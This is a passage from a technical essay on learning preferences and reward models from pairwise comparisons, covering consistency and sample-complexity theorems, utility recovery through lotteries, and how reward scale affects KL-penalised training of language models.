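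Suppose a person chooses answer A over B, B over C, and A over C. Under weak rationalisation, these choices are consistent with the person being indifferent between all the answers, and there are no intermediate texts we could use to test for ties. We can restore the ranking by assuming that the person is never indifferent, as the last section did for finite lists. But we would still need to ask about every text, because the only dense subset of a set of isolated points is the whole set.

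The theorem therefore needs a continuous space in which to place the texts. A reward model contains such a space, made up of the lists of numbers, called features, that its final layer turns into scores. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, point out that two answers with the same features must get the same score. In their example, three answers have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and two-thirds of the time, people choose the third answer over the first. A reward model that uses only the first feature can't distinguish the first answer from the third, so it has to predict that people choose each one half the time.

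In feature space, continuity means that a strict preference still holds after small changes in the features. Whether this is reasonable depends on the features. Deleting the word "not" from a warning about a drug can turn a good answer into a dangerous one, so the assumption is reasonable only if the feature space places the two answers far apart.

#### Linear rewards

The simplest final layer computes a weighted sum of the features, r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is the list of features and w is the list of weights. This closely resembles expected utility, a case that Chambers and colleagues do cover. In that case, each alternative is a lottery with probabilities p over fixed prizes, and its value is v · p, where v lists the utilities of the prizes.

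They show that expected-utility preferences form a closed class of locally strict preferences once the preference that values all prizes equally is excluded. Adding a constant to every utility or doubling them all leaves the preference unchanged, so they require the vector of utilities, v, to have entries that sum to 0 and a length of 1. The remaining values of v form a sphere, which is closed and bounded. They can break a tie between two lotteries without assuming a direction of improvement, by mixing a tiny share of a better lottery into one and a tiny share of a worse lottery into the other.

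The same argument works for linear rewards if the features can take any value in a region such as a box. The order of the answers depends only on the direction of the weight vector w, and the directions form a sphere. If w isn't zero, we can break any tie by moving one answer's features slightly in the direction of w and the other's slightly against it.

Suppose the features are accuracy and brevity. A person accepts a loss of 2 points of brevity for 1 point of accuracy, but refuses a loss of 3. The first choice implies that w₁ ≥ 2w₂, and the second that w₁ ≤ 3w₂. Unless both weights are zero, these inequalities imply that both are positive and that accuracy counts between two and three times as much as brevity. The two choices therefore narrow the possible directions of the weight vector from 360 degrees to about 8. We have to exclude constant rewards because zero weights would fit any choices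 the person made.

Real texts only partly fill the box. There are finitely many texts of any given length, so their features can't be dense, and the comparisons will narrow the weights to a small range of directions but not to a single one. Labellers also compare answers to the same prompt, whereas the third premise requires questions about every pair. Liu and colleagues note that in a linear model, comparisons identify only the directions of the weights that affect differences in reward. A feature that measures only the prompt's difficulty is the same for both answers and cancels out, so its weight could be anything. The analogy with expected utility is therefore best applied to one prompt at a time, or to features that vary between answers to the same prompt.

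#### Neural networks

Developers usually train the features along with the final layer, so the reward is a neural network and the class of possible rewards is much larger. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, 2018) shows that the set of functions a network of fixed size can compute is generally not closed if the weights can be arbitrarily large, although this can depend on the type of network and on how we measure distance. Bounding the weights always makes the set closed.

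The theorem needs a closed set of preferences, which is a different requirement. A tiny network is enough to show the difference. Write relu(t) for t when t is positive and 0 otherwise, a standard building block of neural networks. On the interval from 0 to 1, the functions u_k of the last section are

u_k(x) = 1 − k · relu(x) + (k² / (k − 1)) · relu(x − 1/k).

Two such units can therefore produce all of these misleading functions. Petersen and colleagues prove that the set of functions produced by single-hidden-layer networks of this type is closed when distance is the largest gap between two functions. The preferences still converge to a preference that isn't locally strict. The weights in the formula grow with k, so a bound on the weights would exclude all but finitely many of the u_k in this form.

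A bound on the weights still doesn't guarantee local strictness. A network whose weights are all zero scores every answer the same, and other networks can be flat over part of the space because ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs. To apply Theorem 1, we would have to exclude such functions while keeping the class closed. Excluding constant rewards is enough in the linear case, but here it would leave networks that are flat over only part of the space.

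#### What could replace "more is better"?

For answers in prose, it's hard to find a direction of improvement that everyone accepts. Longer answers are sometimes better and sometimes worse. A correct answer usually beats an incorrect one, but if answers are only right or wrong, correctness can't be used to rank two correct answers, and a correct answer has no slightly more correct neighbour, which the dominance conditions require. A developer could stipulate that more accuracy and more clarity are always better, other things being equal, and build a feature for each. But the features that a language model learns by itself come without such labels, and different readers may want more or less of them.

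With linear rewards, the assumption that each feature has a fixed weight takes the place of the monotonicity assumption. It's a strong assumption, but choices can refute it. Suppose the only feature is length, and a person prefers a 200-word answer to both a 100-word answer and a 300-word answer. No linear reward fits these two choices. If we add the square of the length as a second feature, many linear rewards fit them, including one that peaks at 200 words.

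## How many comparisons do the general results require when answers are noisy?

Theorem 1 applies only if some preference in the class fits every choice. A single mistake can prevent this, for example if someone who likes long answers misreads one and picks a short answer instead. Chambers and colleagues therefore give a second, statistical model in the 2021 paper, in which people usually follow their preference but sometimes choose against it.

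### Random pairs and occasional mistakes

In this model, the person has a fixed true preference. The experimenter draws the two alternatives in each question independently at random, from the same distribution every time. If the person strictly prefers x to y, they choose x with a probability above one half, which may differ from pair to pair. If the person is indifferent, the probability of choosing x can take any value.

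If the alternatives vary continuously, random draws practically never produce the same pair twice, so the experimenter can't correct mistakes by taking the majority answer to a repeated question. The mistakes have to average out over many similar questions.

Suppose answers differ only in length, from 0 to 1,000 words, and a person prefers whichever answer is closer to their ideal length. As in Jamieson and Nowak's setting, each choice suggests which side of the midpoint between the two lengths the ideal is on. The person makes five choices: 600 words over 200, 300 over 700, 700 over 500, 800 over 600, and 800 over 1,000. The second choice implies an ideal below 500 words and the third implies one above 600, so no ideal length fits all five choices.

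Chambers and colleagues pick the preference in the class that contradicts the fewest choices. They call this the Kemeny-minimising estimator, after John Kemeny, who measured the distance between two rankings by counting their disagreements. For the five choices above, the counts are:

| Ideal length | Choices contradicted |
|---|---|
| Below 400 words | 3 |
| 400 to 500 | 2 |
| 500 to 600 | 3 |
| 600 to 700 | 2 |
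| 700 to 900 | 1 |
| Above 900 | 2 |

The estimate can be any length between 700 and 900 words, and it treats the choice of 300 words over 700 as a mistake.

### Why the fewest contradictions lead to the truth

Theorem 2 of the 2021 paper shows that this estimator is consistent, meaning that the probability that it is further than any given distance from the true preference falls to zero as the choices accumulate. Like Theorem 1, Theorem 2 requires the class to be a closed set of locally strict preferences. It replaces the exhaustive experiment with random draws that can land near any pair of alternatives and almost never produce an exact tie.

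To see why it works, suppose the person's ideal is 500 words and they choose the better answer 75% of the time. An ideal of 600 words predicts the same choice as the true one unless the midpoint of the two lengths falls between 500 and 600. If the experimenter draws lengths uniformly, that happens in 18% of questions. In those questions, each choice contradicts one of the two ideals, and three times out of four it contradicts the 600-word ideal. In the long run, 25% of all choices contradict the true ideal and 34% contradict the wrong one.

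The same reasoning applies to any wrong preference in the class. It and the true preference are both locally strict, so they disagree about a whole region of pairs, and random draws will sometimes land in that region. But the class may contain infinitely many wrong preferences, and one of them might fit a particular set of choices by luck. Chambers and colleagues note that in many common settings, every finite set of observations has some locally strict preference that fits it perfectly, including the mistakes. A closed class prevents this overfitting in the long run because it is compact, so the share of choices that each preference contradicts approaches its long-run value uniformly across the class.

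The experimenter doesn't need a model of the person's mistakes. A person might be right 95% of the time about short answers and 55% of the time about long ones, and the experimenter would compute the estimate the same way without knowing either figure. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies the theorem's condition because it always gives the better answer a more than even chance of being picked, but many other patterns of error satisfy it too. The theorem doesn't cover a person who tends to pick the worse answer in some pairs.

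In slides for a 2020 talk, Chambers and colleagues warned that the estimate, the preference with the fewest contradictions, could still be difficult to compute, depending on the class of preferences.

### How flexible the class is

Theorem 2 doesn't show how fast the estimates improve. That depends partly on how easily the class of preferences can fit mistaken answers, which Chambers and colleagues measure by the class's VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension. In their slides, they explain it as a game in which one player proposes k questions and an opponent then chooses the answers that are hardest to fit. The first player wins if some preference in the class fits all the answers. The VC dimension is the largest k for which the first player can always win.

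For people with an ideal length, the VC dimension is 1. The first player can fit either answer to a single question by placing the ideal on the matching side of the midpoint. But if two questions have midpoints of 400 and 600 words, the opponent can answer "shorter" to the first and "longer" to the second, which would require an ideal both below 400 and above 600. For any two questions, the opponent can likewise choose answers that no ideal fits.

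The VC dimension is infinite for the class of all preferences that favor more of both coffee and bread. The first player can use the baskets (1, 8), (2, 7), (3, 6) and so on down to (8, 1). None of these has more of both goods than another, so a preference in the class can rank them in any order. If the player splits them into four pairs, each of the 16 possible patterns of answers fits some preference in the class. With finer quantities, the player can make as many such baskets as they like, so there is no limit to k.

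For expected-utility preferences over lotteries with d prizes, Chambers and colleagues give an upper bound of d + 1 on the VC dimension. Each such preference is given by d utilities, so these preferences have less flexibility to fit the opponent's answers.

### The bound in Theorem 3

Let N(η, δ) be the number of comparisons after which the estimate is within a distance η of the true preference with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever preference in the class is the true one. For a class with a finite VC dimension, Theorem 3 states that

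N(η, δ) = O( (1 / r(η)²) · ln(1/δ) ).

The O means that N grows no faster than the expression in brackets, up to a constant factor, as η and δ shrink. Because δ enters only through a logarithm, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% multiplies the expression by only about 2.3.

The number of comparisons required depends mostly on r(η), which measures how readily choices expose a wrong preference. A random choice agrees with the true preference more often than with a wrong one, and r(η) is the smallest difference between those two rates across all pairs in the class that are at least η apart. For ideals of 500 and 600 words, the difference was 9 percentage points, but it is smaller at the ends of the scale. Ideals of 0 and 100 words give different answers only when the midpoint is below 100, which happens in 2% of questions. If the person is right 75% of the time, the difference is 1 percentage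 point, so r(100 words) = 0.01.

The square comes from sampling error. The share of n choices that agree with a preference typically differs from its long-run value by roughly 1/√n. To detect a difference of 0.01, this error must be about 0.01 or less, which takes on the order of 10,000 choices.

If the VC dimension is infinite, as it is for the coffee and bread class, Theorem 3 doesn't apply. Theorem 2 still holds, so the estimates converge to the true preference, but it doesn't bound the number of comparisons this takes. The experimenter can get a bound by restricting the class, for example to utility functions with a constant elasticity of substitution, a standard family in economics with only a few parameters. But the estimates would then be misleading if the person's preference were outside that family.

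### Lotteries, and a factor of a million

To turn Theorem 3 into a rate, we need to know how fast r(η) shrinks. Chambers and colleagues work this out for lotteries over d prizes (Corollary 4 in the 2020 preprint). As in the last section, they scale the list of utilities so that it sums to 0 and has length 1. The error η is the distance between the estimated list and the true one. The experimenter draws lotteries uniformly.

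They also need an assumption about near-ties, which Theorem 2 did without. They suppose that the person chooses the better lottery with a probability of at least

1/2 + C · |difference in expected utility|^k,

where C and k are positive constants. If k is 1, the person's advantage over a coin toss may shrink in proportion to the difference in expected utility. The Bradley–Terry formula behaves in this way when the margin is small. If k is 2, the advantage may shrink with the square of the difference, so near-ties are noisier still.

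Under these assumptions, the corollary gives

N(η, δ) = O( (1 / η^(8(d − 1) + 4k)) · ln(1/δ) ).

With three prizes and k = 1, the exponent is 20, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 2^20, or about a million. With four prizes, the factor is about 268 million. If k = 0, meaning the person is no worse at near-ties than at other questions, the factor for three prizes is still 65,536.

These factors describe an upper bound, and the number of comparisons the experimenter needs may grow much more slowly. For two preferences that are η apart, the proof uses two small balls of lotteries, each with radius η²/(10d), such that the preferences disagree about every pair with one lottery in each ball. The chance that a random pair falls in the two balls is proportional to η^(4(d − 1)), and the person's advantage over a coin toss on such a pair is at least proportional to η^(2k). Multiplying these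 two quantities gives a lower bound on r(η), and squaring that bound gives the exponent in the corollary.

But the proof ignores many pairs outside the two balls on which the preferences also disagree. With three prizes and an error of 0.1, only about one random pair in three trillion falls in the balls. We can use geometry to calculate how often the preferences disagree overall. The lotteries over three prizes form a triangle, and each preference corresponds to the direction across the triangle in which expected utility rises fastest. An error of 0.1 means that the two directions are about 6 degrees apart. The preferences disagree when the line joining the two lotteries lies in the 6-degree range where expected utility rises under one preference and falls under the other. This happens for about 3% of pairs.

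If we count all of these pairs, r(η) shrinks in proportion to η^(1 + k), whereas the proof allows for η^(8 + 2k). Theorem 3 then gives an exponent of 4 when k is 1, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 16. Most of the factor of a million therefore comes from how the proof counts pairs.

The exponent also varies between settings of the same dimension. In the supplement, Chambers and colleagues derive a bound with exponent 4d + 2k for baskets of d goods. For two goods and k = 1, the exponent is 10, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 1,024. Baskets of two goods and lotteries over three prizes are both two-dimensional, but the supplement uses a different measure of distance between preferences, and its proof uses balls with a radius proportional to η instead of η².

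The 2020 preprint also remarks that the lottery result can be restated as an error that shrinks like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of comparisons. With three prizes, halving the error would then take only 8 times as many comparisons. This rate doesn't follow from Corollary 4, which guarantees only n^(−1/20) for k = 1, and the published supplement doesn't state it. The supplement does extend the lottery bound to bets whose outcome depends on an uncertain state of the world. When there is only one possible state, the extended bound has the same exponent as Corollary 4, so that exponent is better supported than the n^(−1/d) rate.

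### Why near-ties cost so much

As an estimate improves, the questions that could correct it become rarer and harder. Suppose again that a person's ideal is 500 words and the estimate is 600. A choice between 400 and 700 words can tell the two apart, because someone whose ideal is 500 would prefer 400, while someone whose ideal is 600 would prefer 700. These answers are 100 and 200 words from the person's ideal. In any question that separates the two ideals, the answers' distances from the person's ideal differ by at most 200 words.

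Suppose the person's chance of choosing the better answer rises linearly from 50% when the two answers are equally far from the ideal to 100% when one is 1,000 words further away. They are then right at most 60% of the time on the 18% of questions that separate 500 from 600. If the estimate improves to 510 words, only 2% of questions separate it from the truth, and the person is right on those at most 51% of the time. Reducing the error by a factor of 10 therefore reduces the difference in agreement by a factor of about 100. A bound inversely proportional to the square of this difference grows by a factor of about 10,000.

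These last improvements may not be worth much. An estimate of 510 words already gives the same ranking as the true ideal for 98% of random pairs. The proof of Theorem 3 begins with a result about agreement with the person's choices that doesn't involve r(η). For a class with a finite VC dimension, the estimate agrees with new random choices almost as often as the true preference does, and the shortfall shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. Chambers and colleagues need r(η) only to convert this agreement into closeness to the true preference. An experimenter who wants to predict choices between pairs from the same distribution can skip that conversion. It matters to someone who will use the estimate on different pairs, since near-ties in the experiment may reveal a disagreement that matters for those pairs.

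### From a rate to a number

A rate describes how the bound changes as the target becomes more demanding, but it leaves out the constant factor. The preprint's appendix supplies one. Apart from a second term that is negligible here, it shows that

N(η, δ) ≤ (144 · √(V · ln(4e²)) + √(2 · ln(2/δ)))² / r(η)²,

where V is the VC dimension. Suppose we want to find a person's ideal length to within 100 words with 95% confidence, and we know that they are right 75% of the time. Then V is 1 and r(η) is 0.01, and the formula gives about 717 million comparisons.

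In this simple case, a direct calculation shows that 1,000 comparisons bring the estimator's chance of missing by 100 words or more below 1%, even for ideals at the ends of the scale, which are the hardest to find. The general bound is much larger because it has to hold for every class with the same VC dimension and r(η), and because its proof uses inequalities with loose constants.

Even with a sharper constant, the experimenter would still have to work out r(η). Computing the estimate doesn't require knowing how people make mistakes, but r(η) depends on how often they err, especially on near-ties, and on how the experimenter draws the pairs. If the 75% in our example were 55%, r(η) would fall from 0.01 to 0.002, and the bound would be 25 times as large. The choices contain some evidence about error rates, but questions that are nearly ties under one candidate preference may be easy under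 another, so the experimenter can't tell which choices to use without already knowing roughly what the person prefers.

N(η, δ) is also the same for every preference in the class, because it must be large enough for the one that is hardest to learn. A person whose ideal answer is 500 words long is much easier to learn about than someone who always wants the shortest answer, because nine times as many questions separate a 500-word ideal from a 600-word one as separate the shortest ideal from one 100 words longer.

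## Why is a utility function harder to recover than a preference, and when does it matter?

Suppose an experimenter knows that a person always prefers the larger of two numbers from 0 to 1. This describes the preference completely, but the experimenter still has to choose a utility function to represent it. The functions x, x², √x and 1,000x − 7 all fit. In general, if u represents a preference, so does φ(u) for any strictly increasing function φ, because φ never changes which of two utilities is larger.

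Two utility functions can rank options in the same order but differ in the sizes of the gaps between them. For example, the scores (3, 2, 1) and (100, 2, 1) give three options the same ranking, so no choice between two of those options can show which scores are right.

Chambers and colleagues show in *Recovering utility* that if an experimenter picks any utility that fits, the chosen utilities can become useless as the data grow, even if the preference is correct at every stage.

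### Correct preferences, vanishing differences

In their example, a person ranks lotteries over three prizes, C, B and A, by expected utility, and the prizes have utilities −1, 0 and 1. At each stage k, the experimenter divides all three utilities by k and adds the same constant to each, which leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged. To stop the utilities from shrinking to zero, she chooses the constant so that the squares of the three new utilities add up to 1.

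| k | C | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.092 | 0.408 | 0.908 |
| 10 | 0.472 | 0.572 | 0.672 |
| 100 | 0.567 | 0.577 | 0.587 |
| 1,000 | 0.576 | 0.577 | 0.578 |

The utilities in every row rank every lottery correctly. But all three approach 0.577, and a person whose three utilities equaled 0.577 would be indifferent between all lotteries. The zigzags of Proposition 1 also ended in total indifference, but there the estimated preferences were wrong, whereas here only the utility values are.

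The earlier normalisation for expected utility would have prevented this, because it also makes the utilities add up to zero. Under that normalisation, the only utilities that fit are −0.707, 0 and 0.707, whatever k is.

Without lotteries, fixing the scale and the origin isn't enough to identify the utility function. For the person who prefers larger numbers, suppose we require that u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. The functions x, x², x³ and so on all meet this requirement and represent the preference. Under x¹⁰⁰, the utility of 0.9 is about 0.00003, and in the limit every number below 1 has a utility of zero.

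Suppose people prefer more to less, and the estimated preferences fit their choices exactly, including the ties. In *Preference Identification*, Chambers and colleagues prove that for any utility function u\* representing a person's true preference, each estimated preference has a utility function u_k such that the sequence of u_k converges to u\*. An arbitrary choice of u_k may converge to something else or not converge at all.

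An experimenter can know that a good sequence exists without knowing how to find it. The economist Andreu Mas-Colell proved a similar existence result in 1977 and doubted that there was a simple general method for constructing the utilities. Economists also tend to want one particular utility function, such as one with a parameter for a person's attitude to risk. Decision theorists often argue that such a function is recoverable because it is unique. Chambers and colleagues reply that uniqueness is necessary but not sufficient when the data are finite.

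### Money as a yardstick

The experimenter can avoid the problem by defining each utility as the probability that makes the person indifferent between a gamble and a certain prize. Suppose the prizes are sums of money from $0 to $100, with u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1. The utility of $30 is then the probability p at which the person is indifferent between $30 for certain and a gamble that pays $100 with probability p and nothing otherwise. If p is 55%, u(30) = 0.55.

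Theorem 2 of *Recovering utility* shows that utilities defined this way converge whenever the preferences do. Suppose the true utility of $30 is 0.55, but the estimated utilities approach 0.6. Under each estimated preference, $30 is tied with a lottery that pays $100 with probability equal to the estimated utility. Ties survive in the limit, so under the true preference $30 would be tied with a 60% chance of $100. But $30 is also tied with a 55% chance, and the person strictly prefers a 60% chance to a 55% chance. The estimates therefore can't approach 0.6, or any number except 0.55.

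The theorem also covers bets on uncertain events, where a person's choices depend on their beliefs and their attitude to risk. If the preferences converge, the estimates of both also converge.

Another way to use money is to set each lottery's utility equal to its certainty equivalent, the sum the person considers as good as the lottery. Chambers and colleagues prove that certainty equivalents converge too, even if the person doesn't maximise expected utility. The person need only prefer larger sums to smaller ones and never rank a lottery below one it dominates.

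Expected utility and certainty equivalents can represent the same preference with different numbers. Suppose a person's utility for x dollars is √(x/100). An even chance of $0 or $100 then has an expected utility of 0.5, halfway between the utilities of the two prizes. Its certainty equivalent is $25, a quarter of the way from $0 to $100. Both scales rank all lotteries identically. Choosing either scale makes its numbers recoverable, but doesn't show that they measure how much the person likes something.

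For baskets of goods, utility can be measured against baskets with equal quantities of everything. If a person is indifferent between 4 kilos of coffee with 1 loaf and 2 kilos with 2 loaves, the first basket has a utility of 2. Theorem 3 uses this scale for noisy choices. The experimenter again picks the candidate that agrees with the most choices, but the person's probability of choosing the better basket must now exceed one half by at least a fixed amount, even for near-ties.

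The theorem covers two kinds of utility function. Lipschitz utilities have a common limit on how steep they can be. Homothetic preferences stay the same if we multiply both baskets by the same number, so a person who prefers (4, 1) to (1, 3) also prefers (8, 2) to (2, 6). In both cases, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

largest error in utility ≤ C · (K · √(V/n) + √(2 ln(1/δ)/n))^(1/D),

where n is the number of choices, V is the VC dimension of the class, and C and K are constants that don't depend on the person or the sample. The bound is useful only if V is finite.

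For d goods, the theorem gives D = 2d for homothetic preferences and D = d for Lipschitz utilities. But the proof for Lipschitz utilities gives 2d too, so 2d is the safer figure for both. With two goods, halving the error bound then takes 256 times as many choices, compared with 16 times as many if D = d.

All these results need a line of benchmark alternatives. In their 2018 paper, Chambers and colleagues require that the line have no gaps, that everyone agree which direction along it is better, and that it extend far enough for the other alternatives to fall between its points. Sums of money and equal baskets meet these conditions, but answers in prose have no obvious equivalent. A line based on length would have gaps, because no text has between 100 and 101 words, and readers would disagree about whether longer was better. A dangerous answer might also be worse than every answer on the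 line.

### Lotteries between answers

We can use lotteries over the answers as a continuous scale of benchmarks. Suppose a person ranks A above B and B above C. Give A a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0, and offer a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. As p rises from 0 to 1, the lottery changes continuously from C to A. If the person finds B exactly as good as the lottery with p = 0.3, then u(B) = 0.3.

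The experimenter can find this p with ordinary choices between two alternatives. She first offers a choice between B and the lottery with p = 0.5. If the person takes B, u(B) is at least 0.5, and she raises p to 0.75. If they take the lottery, she lowers it to 0.25. Ten choices without mistakes narrow u(B) to a range about 0.001 wide. Real choices would become less consistent as the lottery approached a tie with B.

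Any other utility function that predicts the same choices between lotteries can differ only in its scale and origin. Suppose it gives A the value M and C the value m. It must also tie B with the lottery at p = u(B), so B's value is

M · u(B) + m · (1 − u(B)) = m + (M − m) · u(B).

The same formula holds for every other answer between C and A, so the new function is the old one multiplied by M − m, plus m. We can choose only M and m, whereas with single answers we could choose φ freely.

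A single lottery question can separate the scores (3, 2, 1) from (100, 2, 1) for answers A, B and C. If we offer B or a lottery with a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of C, a person with the first scores takes B, since the lottery would need a 50% chance of A to be as good. A person with the second scores takes the lottery, since a 1-in-99 chance of A would be enough to match B. This question is still a pairwise comparison. We can't recover the numbers from comparisons between single answers because those alternatives contain no risk.

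The method assumes that people maximise expected utility, but Allais showed that they often don't. The resulting utilities also combine how much a person likes the answers with how they feel about risk. This may be the right combination for chatbots, because a language model samples its answers at random, so choosing between two models means choosing between two lotteries over answers.

### Putting different prompts on one scale

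Comparing lotteries over the answers to one prompt still doesn't show how much that prompt matters relative to others. Suppose model 1 gives a good answer to a medical question and a clumsy answer to a request for a birthday poem, while model 2 does the reverse. Two developers agree about which answer to each prompt is better, but one cares more about the medical question and prefers model 1, while the other cares more about the poem and prefers model 2. Their comparisons between answers to the same prompt are identical, so no method that uses only those comparisons can choose the model each developer prefers.

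Whitfill and Slocum use this argument to prove that no training method based on ordinary comparisons can always select the best available model. If a developer's preferences over models satisfy the axioms of expected utility, those preferences fix the reward up to a single positive scale for all prompts and a separate constant for each prompt. The constants don't affect which of two models is better, because both models face the same prompts. Ordinary comparisons don't provide the common scale, however.

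Whitfill and Slocum use money to measure how strongly a labeller prefers one answer to another. Five labellers judged more than 25,000 pairs of answers and stated how much they would pay for the better answer. In one example, the worse answer to a question about data structures was only an error code, and the improvement was worth 6.34 on the study's scale. In another, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" correctly but one was more formal and informative, and the improvement was worth 0.13. An ordinary data set would record each of these comparisons as one win. Labellers reported that stating an amount made each judgment take about 6–10% longer.

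In a test of the amounts, labellers chose between two models that differed on three prompts. A version of DPO trained on the amounts favoured the model the labeller preferred (or one they liked equally) in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, where the version trained on the amounts was right 92% of the time and ordinary DPO 33%. So the order alone usually led to the same model, but when it didn't, using the amounts was much more accurate.

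The amounts are hypothetical, since nobody paid. They also depend on how much money a labeller has, so Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation. This puts the labellers on a similar scale, but it also treats someone who considers all the improvements trivial like someone who considers them all vital. Whitfill and Slocum suggest lottery questions for future work.

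### Which uses need the numbers

When several reward functions fit the data equally well, the ambiguity matters only if they lead to different results. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes this precise. It groups reward functions that would produce the same data, even in unlimited amounts, and separately groups those that would give the same result in a particular use. The data are sufficient for that use if every group of the first kind lies inside a group of the second kind.

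Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the answers to each prompt, so a developer could apply any increasing transformation to the scores, even a different one for each prompt, without changing which answer is chosen. But if a developer pools the answers to many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones, adding 10 to every score for one prompt could change which answers are kept.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to preserve the correct ranking. This is true for best-of-N on a single prompt, but not for reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

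#### Training with a penalty

Written out in full for a single prompt x, the earlier solution to the penalised objective is

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best the developer can do, we can use the formula to rewrite the objective for any model π:

(average reward) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

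The first term on the right doesn't depend on π. The second is zero if π equals π\* and negative otherwise, so π\* is the unique maximizer.

Dividing the probability of one answer by that of another removes Z(x):

π\*(y | x) / π\*(y′ | x) = [π_ref(y | x) / π_ref(y′ | x)] · e^((r(x, y) − r(x, y′))/β).

The rewards affect the model only through their differences, so adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt changes nothing. But multiplying all the rewards by 2 changes the model, unless the developer also doubles β. The table shows the results for three answers that the reference model produces equally often.

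| Rewards for C, B, A | β | Probability of C | Probability of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| 5, 6, 7 | 1 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| 0, 2, 4 | 1 | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% |
| 0, 2, 4 | 2 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| 0, 1, 10 | 1 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 99.98% |

All five rows rank the answers in the same order.

A reward with the right order but the wrong differences can make a model worse than it was before training. Suppose the true rewards are (0, 1, 2), β is 1, and the developer does want to balance reward against drift in this way. The reference model scores 1.00 on the true objective, since its average reward is 1 and it hasn't drifted. The best possible model scores 1.31. If the developer trains on (0, 1, 10) instead, the model almost always answers A. Its average reward is nearly 2, but the penalty is about 1.10, so it scores only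 0.90, which is lower than the reference model.

The exact differences between rewards matter less when β is small. With rewards of (0, 1, 2) and β = 0.1, the model already answers A more than 99.99% of the time, and larger gaps would hardly change that percentage. But a small β also lets training exploit errors in the reward more.

Developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model to infer how much better one answer is than another from how often people choose each. *ResponseRank* (2025) argues that RLHF would probably struggle if these learned differences were arbitrary. RLHF's success is therefore some evidence that they contain real information, although training can improve a model even if they are only roughly right.

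#### Choosing a transformation on purpose

Increasing transformations of a reward preserve the order of answers but change the trained model, so a developer can ask which transformation gives the best results. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) considers two answers, one that beats a reference answer 99% of the time and one that beats it 99.9% of the time. With the usual Bradley–Terry rewards and β = 1, training multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about 10. If the reference answer is already good, a reader may hardly notice the difference between the two answers.

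One proposal is to replace the reward r with log σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reward of the reference answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the logarithm of the probability that an answer beats the reference. The relative increase then falls from a factor of 10 to about 1.01. Subtracting r_ref is necessary because comparisons determine the reward only up to an additive constant for each prompt, and the result of a nonlinear transformation would otherwise depend on that constant.

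The numbers matter again when a developer adds two rewards together, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. If one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both, and another beats it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness, the sums of their usual rewards are equal, so training doesn't favour either answer. With the transformed rewards, training favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8. The transformation doesn't change how each reward ranks the answers, so separate comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness can't show which sum is right. Wang and colleagues justify the transformed sum by assuming that the developer wants answers that are good in both respects.

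#### Decisions under uncertainty

Skalse and colleagues study agents that take a series of actions and collect a reward at each step. If a developer wants only the policy with the highest expected reward, many different reward functions lead to the same policy. Fewer reward functions do so if the policy chooses better actions more often but not always, and similarly for penalised training.

Skalse and colleagues point out that the order of outcomes isn't enough to find the best policy when the results of actions are uncertain. If one action leads to B for certain and another leads to A or C with equal probability, the two are equally good when the rewards for A, B and C are (3, 2, 1), but the risky one is far better when they are (100, 2, 1). So even a complete, error-free ranking of the outcomes doesn't tell the agent what to do. Choices between lotteries over outcomes would, because they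 determine the total rewards up to scale and origin.

Rankings can contain more information when rewards add up over several steps. Suppose a person ranks sequences of two outcomes by their total reward, with no discount for delay. If they prefer A followed by C to B followed by B, then r(A) + r(C) > 2r(B), so r(A) exceeds r(B) by more than r(B) exceeds r(C). Skalse and colleagues find that noiseless rankings of such sequences may fix the rewards up to scale or reveal little more than their order, depending on the environment.

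### Putting a price on the ambiguity

Skalse and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no answer, so a reward fails whether it would cause a tiny loss or a disaster. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead measure the size of the possible loss. For each decision, they find the greatest loss it could cause under any reward that fits the data, then choose the decision for which this loss is smallest.

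Suppose we know that a person prefers A to B and B to C, and we have set r(A) = 1 and r(C) = 0. The reward of B could be anything between 0 and 1. If we have to estimate it, 0.5 is the safest guess, with an error of at most 0.5. Asking whether the person prefers B to a lottery with equal chances of A and C halves the range and reduces the greatest possible error to 0.25. If we only have to choose the best answer, we can choose A with zero loss and don't need to ask anything.

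Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the method with a simulated person, Alice, who values three objects on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. They estimate how much better one driving policy is for her than another, using one demonstration and five comparisons of routes or policies. The true difference is 0.39, but among the rewards that fit the data it ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. Their algorithm returns the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. Using an arbitrary reward that fits the data could produce an error of up to 1.64.

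The range includes both positive and negative numbers, so the data don't even show which policy Alice prefers. The method can't supply the missing information, but a developer can use it to see that six pieces of feedback aren't enough for this decision. It assumes that the true reward is among those that fit the data and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Without some limit on the rewards, the greatest possible error could be infinite, because rewards of (100, 2, 1), or anything more extreme, could still fit a ranking of A, B and C.

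## How does the Bradley–Terry model get numbers out of choices?

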